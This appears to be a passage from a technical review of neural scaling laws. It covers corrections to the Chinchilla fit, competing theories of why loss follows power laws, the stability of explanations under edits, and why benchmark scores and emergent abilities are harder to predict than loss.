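| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The paper contained two mistakes. It printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger its stopping rule. One of the lead researchers later confirmed this.

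Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. To measure uncertainty, the team refitted the formula to many random subsets of the runs. Each refit barely moved from its starting point, so they all gave nearly the same values. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a correctly computed interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

Correcting the mistakes strengthened the study's main conclusion. The original constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with the first two methods. For Gopher's compute budget, they give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's size and training data.

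The corrected formula also shows why the best balance is hard to measure:

| | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

A fourfold difference in size changes the predicted loss by less than 0.03 nats. Because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum, a small error in the measured losses can greatly shift the estimated best size. The difference still matters for compute, since by the same formula a well-balanced model would need only about 43% of Gopher's compute to match its loss.

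### How much the fit itself decides

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that DeepMind never released the raw equal-compute data, so the recovered points became a standard test set. A few of these runs can change the fit considerably. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the 221 runs of up to 4 billion parameters without removing the high-loss ones. This gave an exponent of 0.67 for the best model size, with an interval of 0.664 to 0.678, which excludes the 0.51 that Besiroglu and colleagues got from largely the same points. The fit still predicted the losses of the larger models with an average error of about 2%. Removing the high-loss runs reduced the error to 1.34%, and a curve with some extra bend reduced it to 0.79%.

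The search for the best constants is another source of error. The standard procedure starts from a grid of initial guesses, improves each one and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. On four published sets of runs, the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Using more starting points did not always help. On the runs for Meta's Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than a grid of 3,125.

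Readers often can't check for such problems because many papers omit the details that explain the difference between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 did not describe how they fitted their curves, 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and only 19 provided analysis code.

### Reports of a slowdown

Two papers from 2025 argue that loss falls more slowly than the laws predict. In one, *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters. Curves fitted to the early part of training predicted lower losses than the models later reached, especially for the larger models. The researchers attribute the gap to repetitive data, from which a model learns less with each new document, and to training small models on a great deal of text. Their example of the latter is Llama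 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Developers can choose such a ratio deliberately, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Chen and colleagues propose a version of the Chinchilla formula in which extra factors multiply the size and data terms. It fits their runs better than the original, as expected of a formula with more adjustable constants. The theory behind it is weaker, since their equation for repetitive data, taken literally, makes performance fall as data is added. They also tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so their experiments can't show what happens at very large scale.

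Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, offer a different explanation. Cross-entropy is the technical name for the loss used here. They group a model's predictions by rank, meaning how many wrong tokens the model scored above the right one, and split the loss exactly into three parts:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy measures how widely the right token's rank varies, and is zero if the rank is always the same. Self-alignment measures the mismatch between how often each rank occurs and the share of probability the model gives to right tokens of that rank. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of the typical probabilities the model gives to right tokens at each rank. Suppose the right token ranks first in 75% of cases, with a typical probability of 0.6, and second in the other 25%, with a typical probability of 0.1.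 Error-entropy is then 0.56, self-alignment is 0.04, and confidence is ln 0.7 = −0.36. The loss is error-entropy plus self-alignment minus confidence, which is 0.56 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.96.

Across 32 released models, Yan and colleagues found that only the error-entropy part of the loss fell consistently as a power law of model size. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. The loss would therefore look like a power law among small models and flatten among larger ones, where the other parts make up more of it.

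The decomposition is algebraically sound, but there is only weak evidence that error-entropy is what scales. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, a power law fitted to all the models scored 0.86, 0.90 and 0.72 for error-entropy on three kinds of text, against 0.84, 0.87 and 0.67 for the ordinary loss. On one kind of text, the ordinary loss fitted better within two of the three model families tested. The models also differed in training data and method. Most importantly, the fitted power laws had no floor, and any quantity that approaches a floor will seem to slow down when compared with such a law. Neither paper shows that a law with a floor fails for very large models.

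Forecasts can also overestimate loss, as a baseline of the Chinchilla form did in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) for the largest models tested, which had about 1 billion parameters.

### Forecasting large runs from small ones

Several recent forecasts of loss have been accurate, although a survey cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) judged scaling estimates from small models unreliable. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted losses for models of up to 7 billion parameters, which were larger than any in its fit and partly trained on new mixtures of data. Its average error was 0.15% and its maximum was 0.96%. Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with more compute than their earlier runs, and its loss of 2.943 matched the predicted trend. *Predict before you train* (2026) extrapolated furthest, forecasting the losses of five particle-physics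 models at up to 113 times the compute used in the fit, all to within 0.7%.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and uses it to predict the loss of models of up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8%, which is 0.24 nats at a loss of 3, so the paper overstates its results when it says that the law "transfers cleanly".

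Even a 1% error in the loss is significant, because most of the loss is an irreducible floor. At Chinchilla's size, 1% of the loss is 0.02 nats, about an eighth of the loss above the floor. By the corrected formula, removing that much would take about twice the compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the uncertainty in a prediction grows with the logarithm of the gap between the largest run in the fit and the target. If the exponent is wrong by 0.02, the predicted loss above the floor is wrong by about 5% at ten times the largest run's compute and 15% at a thousand times.

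### A durable form with changeable exponents

The general form of the law has held up in later tests. Loss falls smoothly towards a floor, with diminishing returns to both model size and data, and curves of this kind have repeatedly predicted the results of larger runs. The exponents have changed much more. For loss against compute, Kaplan et al. reported an exponent of 0.050, Porian et al. found about 0.1 after allowing for a floor, and the two sets of Chinchilla constants imply 0.155 and 0.178. The estimated exponent for how the best model size grows with compute fell from 0.73 to about 0.50.

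Kaplan et al. made this error despite running a large, controlled training sweep, and a good fit would not have revealed it. When Porian and colleagues copied the 2020 set-up, the points lay almost perfectly on a straight line, with a fit score of 0.998 out of 1. Yet on one data set the exponent was 0.864, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.90, far from the corrected value. The error came from how Kaplan et al. counted compute and trained the small models, so more runs of the same kind would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. Anyone who plots another property against parameter count must also decide whether to count embedding parameters.

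## Theories of why loss follows a power law, and what they imply for other measures

The measured exponents have changed so much that a theory able to predict them would be valuable. Such a theory might also show which other quantities should follow a power law, but researchers have not agreed on one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, lists at least three explanations and describes the causes as "poorly understood". Most proposals trace the exponent to a pattern in the training data, while a newer one traces it mainly to the design of the network.

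### Cutting a data manifold into smaller pieces

A thousand-pixel image is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, but almost every point in that space looks like static. Realistic images occupy a much thinner region. A data manifold is an idealised version of that region, a smooth surface of some lower dimension d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a trained network as fitting a smooth function on such a surface.

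Their argument starts with a d-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1. Cut it into N small cubes, one per parameter, so that each has sides of length s = N^(−1/d). If the model gives a single value to each small cube, its error is proportional to s, because a smooth function changes little over a short distance. If it fits a sloping plane in each cube, the error is proportional to s². Networks built from ReLUs, a common unit that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, produce functions of this second kind. Their squared error is proportional to s⁴, so

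L − E ∝ N^(−4/d).

Cross-entropy behaves the same way, because its distance from the floor is roughly a squared error when the predicted probabilities are nearly right. With d = 8, the exponent 4/d is 0.5, and halving the sides of the cubes takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters. With d = 40, it takes about a trillion times as many, which would explain why the loss can fall smoothly over so many orders of magnitude. The exponent 4/d is a lower bound, since a network can do better on a function with simple structure.

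Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks of different sizes to imitate "teacher" networks with random parameters and between 2 and 19 active inputs. They estimated d from the students' internal activations by comparing each point's distances to its nearest neighbours. The estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. In a harder test, they added together two teachers with separate inputs and dimensions of about 3 and 5. The combined dimension was the sum of the two, as expected, but the exponent depended only on the larger, because a student can learn the two parts separately.

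The evidence from language is much weaker. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the two researchers measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This satisfies the inequality but is far from the equality they hoped for. Their method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. The later correction to the exponent makes the mismatch worse, since the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.35 implies a dimension of only about 11.

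Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to training data. More examples leave smaller distances between neighbouring points on the manifold, so the loss also falls as a power of D, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. They called this resolution-limited scaling, and it applies when the other resource, here model size, is effectively unlimited. When one resource is fixed and the other becomes very large, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks with an exponent of 1 in data or network width, whatever the data looks like. This variance-limited scaling occurs because random fluctuations average out.

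Their experiments found exponents close to 1 where the theory predicts them, across several architectures and data sets. The link between exponent and dimension was clearer with artificial teachers than on standard image collections. The two kinds of scaling can also occur together. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the resource limiting the model shows a resolution-limited exponent, while the other shows a variance-limited one.

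### Learning skills in order of use

Text has no obvious manifold, since it consists of separate tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead assume that a model learns many separate facts and skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Continuing a numbered list might be one such skill. A well-trained model learns the most useful skills first, and a larger model has room for more of them.

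Rank the skills by how often a prediction needs them, and suppose the frequency of skill k follows a power law, p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)). Suppose also that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model with the first n skills still pays the extra penalty b − a whenever a prediction needs one of the others:

L − a = (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^(−α).

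The sum of the remaining frequencies falls as a power law with an exponent one smaller than that of the individual frequencies. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss above its floor falls as N^(−α).

For data, the theory assumes that a model needs to see some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn from D examples then has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so the number of skills learned, n, grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the exponent for data is α/(1+α). This is always smaller than the exponent for parameters, α. In fits to language models, however, the data exponent is larger. The refitted Chinchilla law has exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the theory would predict 0.26 for data.

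The mechanism works on data designed for it. Michaud's team built a task from 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Solving each puzzle meant determining whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. As network size increased, networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, while the average loss fell as a smooth power law.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether language models behave like this by recording the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, a published family of different sizes trained on the same text. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model tested, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit. Most tokens had a loss near zero, and their share rose with model size, but the mean came mostly from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. On some tokens the loss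 dropped suddenly at one model size. More often it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most predictions draw on many skills. The team acknowledged that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sudden drops might be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

They also looked for the skills themselves by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouping those with similar gradients, on the theory that such predictions use the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, including one made up of continuations of number sequences. Group size fell with rank with a slope of −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, and they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is a weak test of the exponent, because a slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, and an error of 0.2 either way allows anything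 from 0.04 to 0.44.

The prediction has since changed because Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor. This nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

### Power laws in the spectrum of the data

The same sum appears in a more mathematical setting. A large set of images varies most along one direction, which is a combination of pixels. The next direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The amounts of variation, in order, are the spectrum of the data. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that over a wide range the spectrum of a standard image collection falls as i^(−(1+α)), where i is the rank of the direction. They found the same pattern in Wikipedia text, but they measured the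 text after a trained GPT-2 model had turned the tokens into lists of numbers, so the pattern could partly come from GPT-2.

A model that captures the first N directions misses the rest, and the missing variation is proportional to N^(−α). The three physicists worked this out exactly for a simple model that computes N random combinations of hidden features and fits a linear function to them. When the fit includes a suitable safeguard against overfitting, the loss is close to

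L ∝ (1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α,

where T is the number of training examples and M is the number of hidden features that generate the data. The first part is the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues with equal exponents for size and data. It favours increasing N and T at the same rate, as the Chinchilla study recommends.

The last term hardly matters while N and T are far below M, but as they approach M, the loss departs from the power law. Nobody knows the value of M for language. The solution also shows that the structure of the data matters ("power-law in, power-law out", as Maloney and his co-authors put it), since data without any pattern in its spectrum gives no scaling law.

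Bahri and colleagues connected this account to the manifold theory. The spectrum of a smooth function on a low-dimensional surface must fall quickly, and it falls faster when the dimension is lower. In the simplest cases, the dimension determines the spectrum, which in turn determines the scaling exponent. But both derivations rely on models much simpler than a Transformer. The solvable model never learns its own features and minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) moves a step closer to real networks by working out how power-law spectra change as they pass through random nonlinear layers.

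### Too many features for the available dimensions

All these theories assume that a small model leaves out whatever it has no room for. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that language models instead represent everything by letting the representations overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens may represent each one as a direction in a space of only a few thousand dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the signal for one feature interferes with others.

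When a space of m dimensions holds many more than m vectors, their typical squared overlap is at least about 1/m. Leakage between them adds a squared error of that size, so the loss from interference is inversely proportional to the width of the network.

The three researchers checked this in a toy network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs it. By changing one training setting, they could make the network represent only the most frequent features or all of them. In the first case the loss was the total frequency of the missing features, as in the skill theory, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. In the second case the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line, and the exponent changed only when the frequencies were very uneven.

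Liu and colleagues then examined four families of released models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the final layer fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the size-dependent part of the loss had an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in m. The agreement is good, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit can't show that width alone caused the improvement. They say they have not solved their toy model rigorously. The toy model also has no Transformer layers and does not explain why language models end up in superposition.

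Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add terms for depth and training:

L = E + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3).

Here ℓ is the number of layers, and τ measures how far training has progressed, allowing for the learning rate. The depth term assumes that layers do similar things and that their errors average out. The training term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. To make one token nearly certain, the scores must become very large, and progress slows as they grow. Since N is about 12m²ℓ, the best shape keeps width and depth in proportion, and the first two terms together fall as N^(−1/3). If τ is proportional to the amount of text, the data exponent is also 1/3. Parameters and tokens should then grow in equal proportion, and the loss above its floor should fall as C^(−1/6). This exponent, about 0.167, lies between the two Chinchilla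 values of 0.155 and 0.178.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu fit about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with the exponents left free and got 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width result is impressive, the depth result is imprecise, and the data result is about three standard errors below a third. Liu attributes the gap in the data exponent to text being an imperfect proxy for τ. A fit that used τ directly, on Pythia models, gave exponents close to a third.

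### Evidence that divides the theories

If the exponents come from the data rather than the network, changing the data should change them. To test this, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power-law curves fitted the loss much better than exponential ones. A scaling law therefore doesn't require a power law in the data, at least on this simple task.

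The same experiments also weaken the case for the fixed-exponent account. The team trained the same kind of two-layer model on sequences of increasing complexity. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 on text in which each token depended only on the one before, 0.55 on text written by a one-layer Transformer, and 0.50 on real web text. The exponent for data stayed between about 0.4 and 0.55. Liu and Gore intend their formula for large, well-trained models, so it may not apply to the small ones in these experiments.

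*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (early 2026) predicts the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens in a text collection fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the exponents of models trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory applies only when data is the bottleneck.

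The theories also make different predictions about reusing text. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of new text, so further passes through a large and varied collection should keep lowering the loss. In the skill theory, a model can't learn a skill that appears too rarely in its collection, and repeating the collection adds no new examples. Long training runs on repeated text could help decide between the two theories.

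Matching a measured exponent to within a few hundredths is weaker evidence for a theory than it seems, because the measured value can vary by much more than that depending on the fit. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately at each model size, the data exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6, and it also depended on which part of the range they fitted. They suggest that using the best possible training method at every size might even remove the power law in parameters, because small models often fail to learn things they have the capacity to represent.

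### From loss to explanation stability

None of these theories yields a law for explanation stability. They describe average error on inputs like those in the training data, but stability tests use texts with deleted words and typos, which may lie off the data manifold.

The exponent also depends on how one scores the model, as in the image results of Hestness and colleagues. When Sharma and Kaplan replaced the squared error with the error raised to a power p, the theory predicted an exponent of 2p/d, and their experimental results matched.

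The theories can be extended beyond the original papers to predict the flip rate. In the manifold theory, a larger model comes closer to the true function, so its word scores should come closer to the true scores, at least for texts on the manifold. The flip rate would then approach that of a perfect model, which need not be zero, because even a perfect model's explanation has to change if an edit deletes the word that decided the case. In the skill theory, suppose that learning a skill lowers the flip rate by a fixed amount on the texts that need it. The average flip rate would then have the same exponent as the loss, but only if the test texts used each skill as often as the training text does. A set of film reviews almost certainly would not meet this condition.

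### An illustration with gaps and noise

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. An explanation flips when an edit pushes the second-ranked word above the first. Let g be the gap between their scores before the edit, and let f(g) be the density of gaps across many texts, so that f(0) says how common near-ties are. Suppose the edit adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the gap, and ignore all the other words. The flip probability is

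P = ∫ f(g) · Φ(−g/σ) dg ≈ f(0) · σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 · f(0) · σ,

where the integral runs over all positive gaps and Φ(−z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −z. The approximation holds when σ is small. Only gaps of about the size of σ or less are in much danger, and their share of all texts is proportional to f(0) · σ. So if σ falls as a power of model size and f(0) stays the same, the flip rate falls with the same exponent.

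Suppose σ is 0.05 for the smallest model and halves with every tenfold increase in size, an exponent of 0.30. In one set of texts, the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so f(0) = 2. In another set, every gap is exactly 0.1, which gives the highest flip rate possible when no gap is smaller than 0.1.

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
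| Flip rate, gaps from 0 to 0.5 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Flip rate, every gap 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴% |

The flip rate on the first set of texts follows a power law. On the second set, flips vanish faster than any power law, because the noise must exceed a fixed threshold to cause one. Both rows use the same models and differ only in the texts. The two flip rates are close at the smallest size, so measuring them there would do little to predict how they differ at larger sizes.

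Exact ties are a third possibility, and they can arise when a program rounds its scores. Suppose two words tie for first place in 10% of texts and the program always picks the earlier one. If the edit adds any noise, the later word scores higher in about half of those texts, which leaves a 5% flip rate however small σ becomes. If the program rounds the scores again after the edit, small noise usually disappears and the program still picks the earlier word. The flip rate then depends more on the tie-breaking rule than on the model.

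Larger models might also change f(0). If a classifier gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, removing any single word may barely change its output, so all the scores shrink and the gaps cluster near zero. Less noise would then not guarantee fewer flips, because flips depend on the noise relative to the gaps. There appear to be no published measurements of how σ changes with model size. It can't be inferred from flip rates alone, because they depend on both σ and f(0). A study would need to record the full scores before and after each edit, preferably across a training sweep.

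### Superposition and the inside of a model

When features overlap in superposition, a single neuron or direction no longer has a single meaning. Superposition therefore matters more for explanations based on the network's internals than for leave-one-out scores. Liu lists interpretability among the things superposition makes harder.

The difficulty may grow with model size. In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, the number of features with only small overlaps can rise to about m²/2, where m is the network's width. A width of 1,024 would allow roughly 500,000 such features and a width of 4,096 roughly 8 million, which is four times as many per dimension. They also recommend encouraging superposition to improve the performance of small models, so a developer following that advice might gain efficiency but make the model harder to interpret.

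The same theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. The squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, so any two features interfere less in a wider model, and if the number of features in language is fixed, a wider model has fewer of them per dimension. The researchers do not claim that larger models are harder to interpret. They also treated tokens as the features when they applied the toy results to real models, although a network may represent many more abstract things. A larger model could quite possibly give more stable word rankings while its internal features become harder to separate.

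## Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but developers mostly want to know which tasks it will be able to do. They measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores were therefore a natural first choice for extending the loss laws, and researchers who tried this found that a trend can depend heavily on the scoring rule.

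### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of compute, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

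Such jumps can mislead developers. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives a much steadier picture:

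| Accuracy per token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if all ten must be right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first model in the table gets half its tokens right, but it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. A model with a weak ability can therefore appear to have none when the test is small.

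The three researchers checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two of the 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which give no partial credit. They even produced apparent emergence in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network labelled several images in a row correctly.

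Their formula limits how sudden such a jump can be if the loss per token falls as a power of model size. The logarithm of the score is the answer's length times the logarithm of the accuracy per token, so a longer answer shifts the whole curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic size axis. With an exponent of 0.35, the refitted Chinchilla law's value for parameter count, the score can rise by at most about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. All-or-nothing scoring can explain a bigger jump only if the loss on that task falls faster than the loss on ordinary text.

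### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores stayed flat. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps in scores, because many occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold, because a model gets no credit for a question until it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other.

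Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested that answer. They trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their scores on 12 benchmarks with their training loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems), scores stayed at about chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

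Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exam benchmarks with the probability of the right answer, which changes continuously, and the turning point remained. It also remained under the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, although that score had already been improving before the turning point. Such early improvement can be misleading, because a model that stops putting high probability on wrong answers and spreads it evenly over four options gets a better Brier score without answering more questions correctly. After the turning point the scores improved gradually, but nobody could have predicted where it would occur by extrapolating from models with a loss above 2.2.

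Chance during training can also produce a jump. The 2025 paper *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* is one of two studies that compared copies of a model trained from different random seeds.

In its experiments, small models trained on addition fell into two separate groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The two groups remained separate when models were scored by their largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously. If increasing model size gradually raises the share of random seeds that produce a successful model, the average over many seeds rises smoothly, but a researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the effect of the seed in Pythia models and finds that the training step at which an ability appears is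 also random. Intervening on a handful of attention heads, the units that combine information from different tokens, could bring out an ability before the model would have acquired it naturally. This suggests that some jumps reflect a real change inside the network.

A flat average can also hide two opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) grouped questions by difficulty. Scores on hard questions first fell with scale and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends cancelled out at first, and the overall score rose sharply only when scores on easy questions began to rise for the second time.

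The dispute over emergent abilities has narrowed since 2023. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo never claimed that such abilities are impossible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the trend

Even without a jump, a multiple-choice score follows compute less closely than loss does. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained this by examining each step of the scoring, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. They started with the probability a model gives the right answer among everything it might write. For about 90% of the questions in a school science set, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of this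 probability was above 0.75.

The next step divides that probability by the total probability of all the listed options. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation. Computing accuracy, which involves picking the option with the highest probability, weakened the correlation further. The Brier score is continuous, but using it did not restore the correlation.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose that, as a model grows, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model has become better at predicting the right answer, but that answer's share of their combined probability has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the model now picks the wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore requires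 predicting how the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers change.

### From compute to loss to task error

One response is to forecast the loss first and convert it into a task score afterwards. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They first fitted a law that predicts loss from compute and the number of tokens per parameter. They then fitted a second curve,

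error = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where L is the loss, ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ set how quickly errors disappear as the loss falls. Feeding the predicted loss into the second curve gives a predicted error rate.

The method worked well for averages. It used six smaller models to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks, with a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model. The predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error on the three collections, but by 2% to 82% on four individual benchmarks. Leaving out the largest of the six models raised the 0.05% prediction error to 10.64%.

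Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance, since scores on the others would have been mostly noise. This rule is reasonable, but it excludes the tasks on which a forecast of new abilities would be most useful.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend. The two papers' results are compatible despite their opposing titles, because one describes an average over selected tasks and the other describes every task separately. The 39% figure depends on this list of tasks and on models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so it does not apply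 to language models in general.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in the set-up could change the trend. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one text collection looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On one of them, a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups' set-ups differed in several details, including the number of answer options.

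### Direct forecasts and hints

A team at Apple skipped the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison with methods that go through the loss, the direct law had an average error of about 2%, against 6% to 7% for the others. The researchers think that the two-stage methods do worse because errors in the first stage carry over into the second. In another comparison, covering 12 benchmarks, the direct law's average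 error was 4.7%, and it ranged from 0.6% on science questions to 13% on a programming test.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. When every small model scores near zero, almost any curve fits. For example, a standard forecast from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models was that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 12%.

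That example comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, who make the test easier until small models can score on it. They may show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, they add a stronger model's scores for each possible next token to those of the model under test. They then fit one S-shaped curve to all the results, with

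β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃

as its input, where C is compute or model size and H is the amount of help. More help therefore has the same effect on the curve as more scale, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

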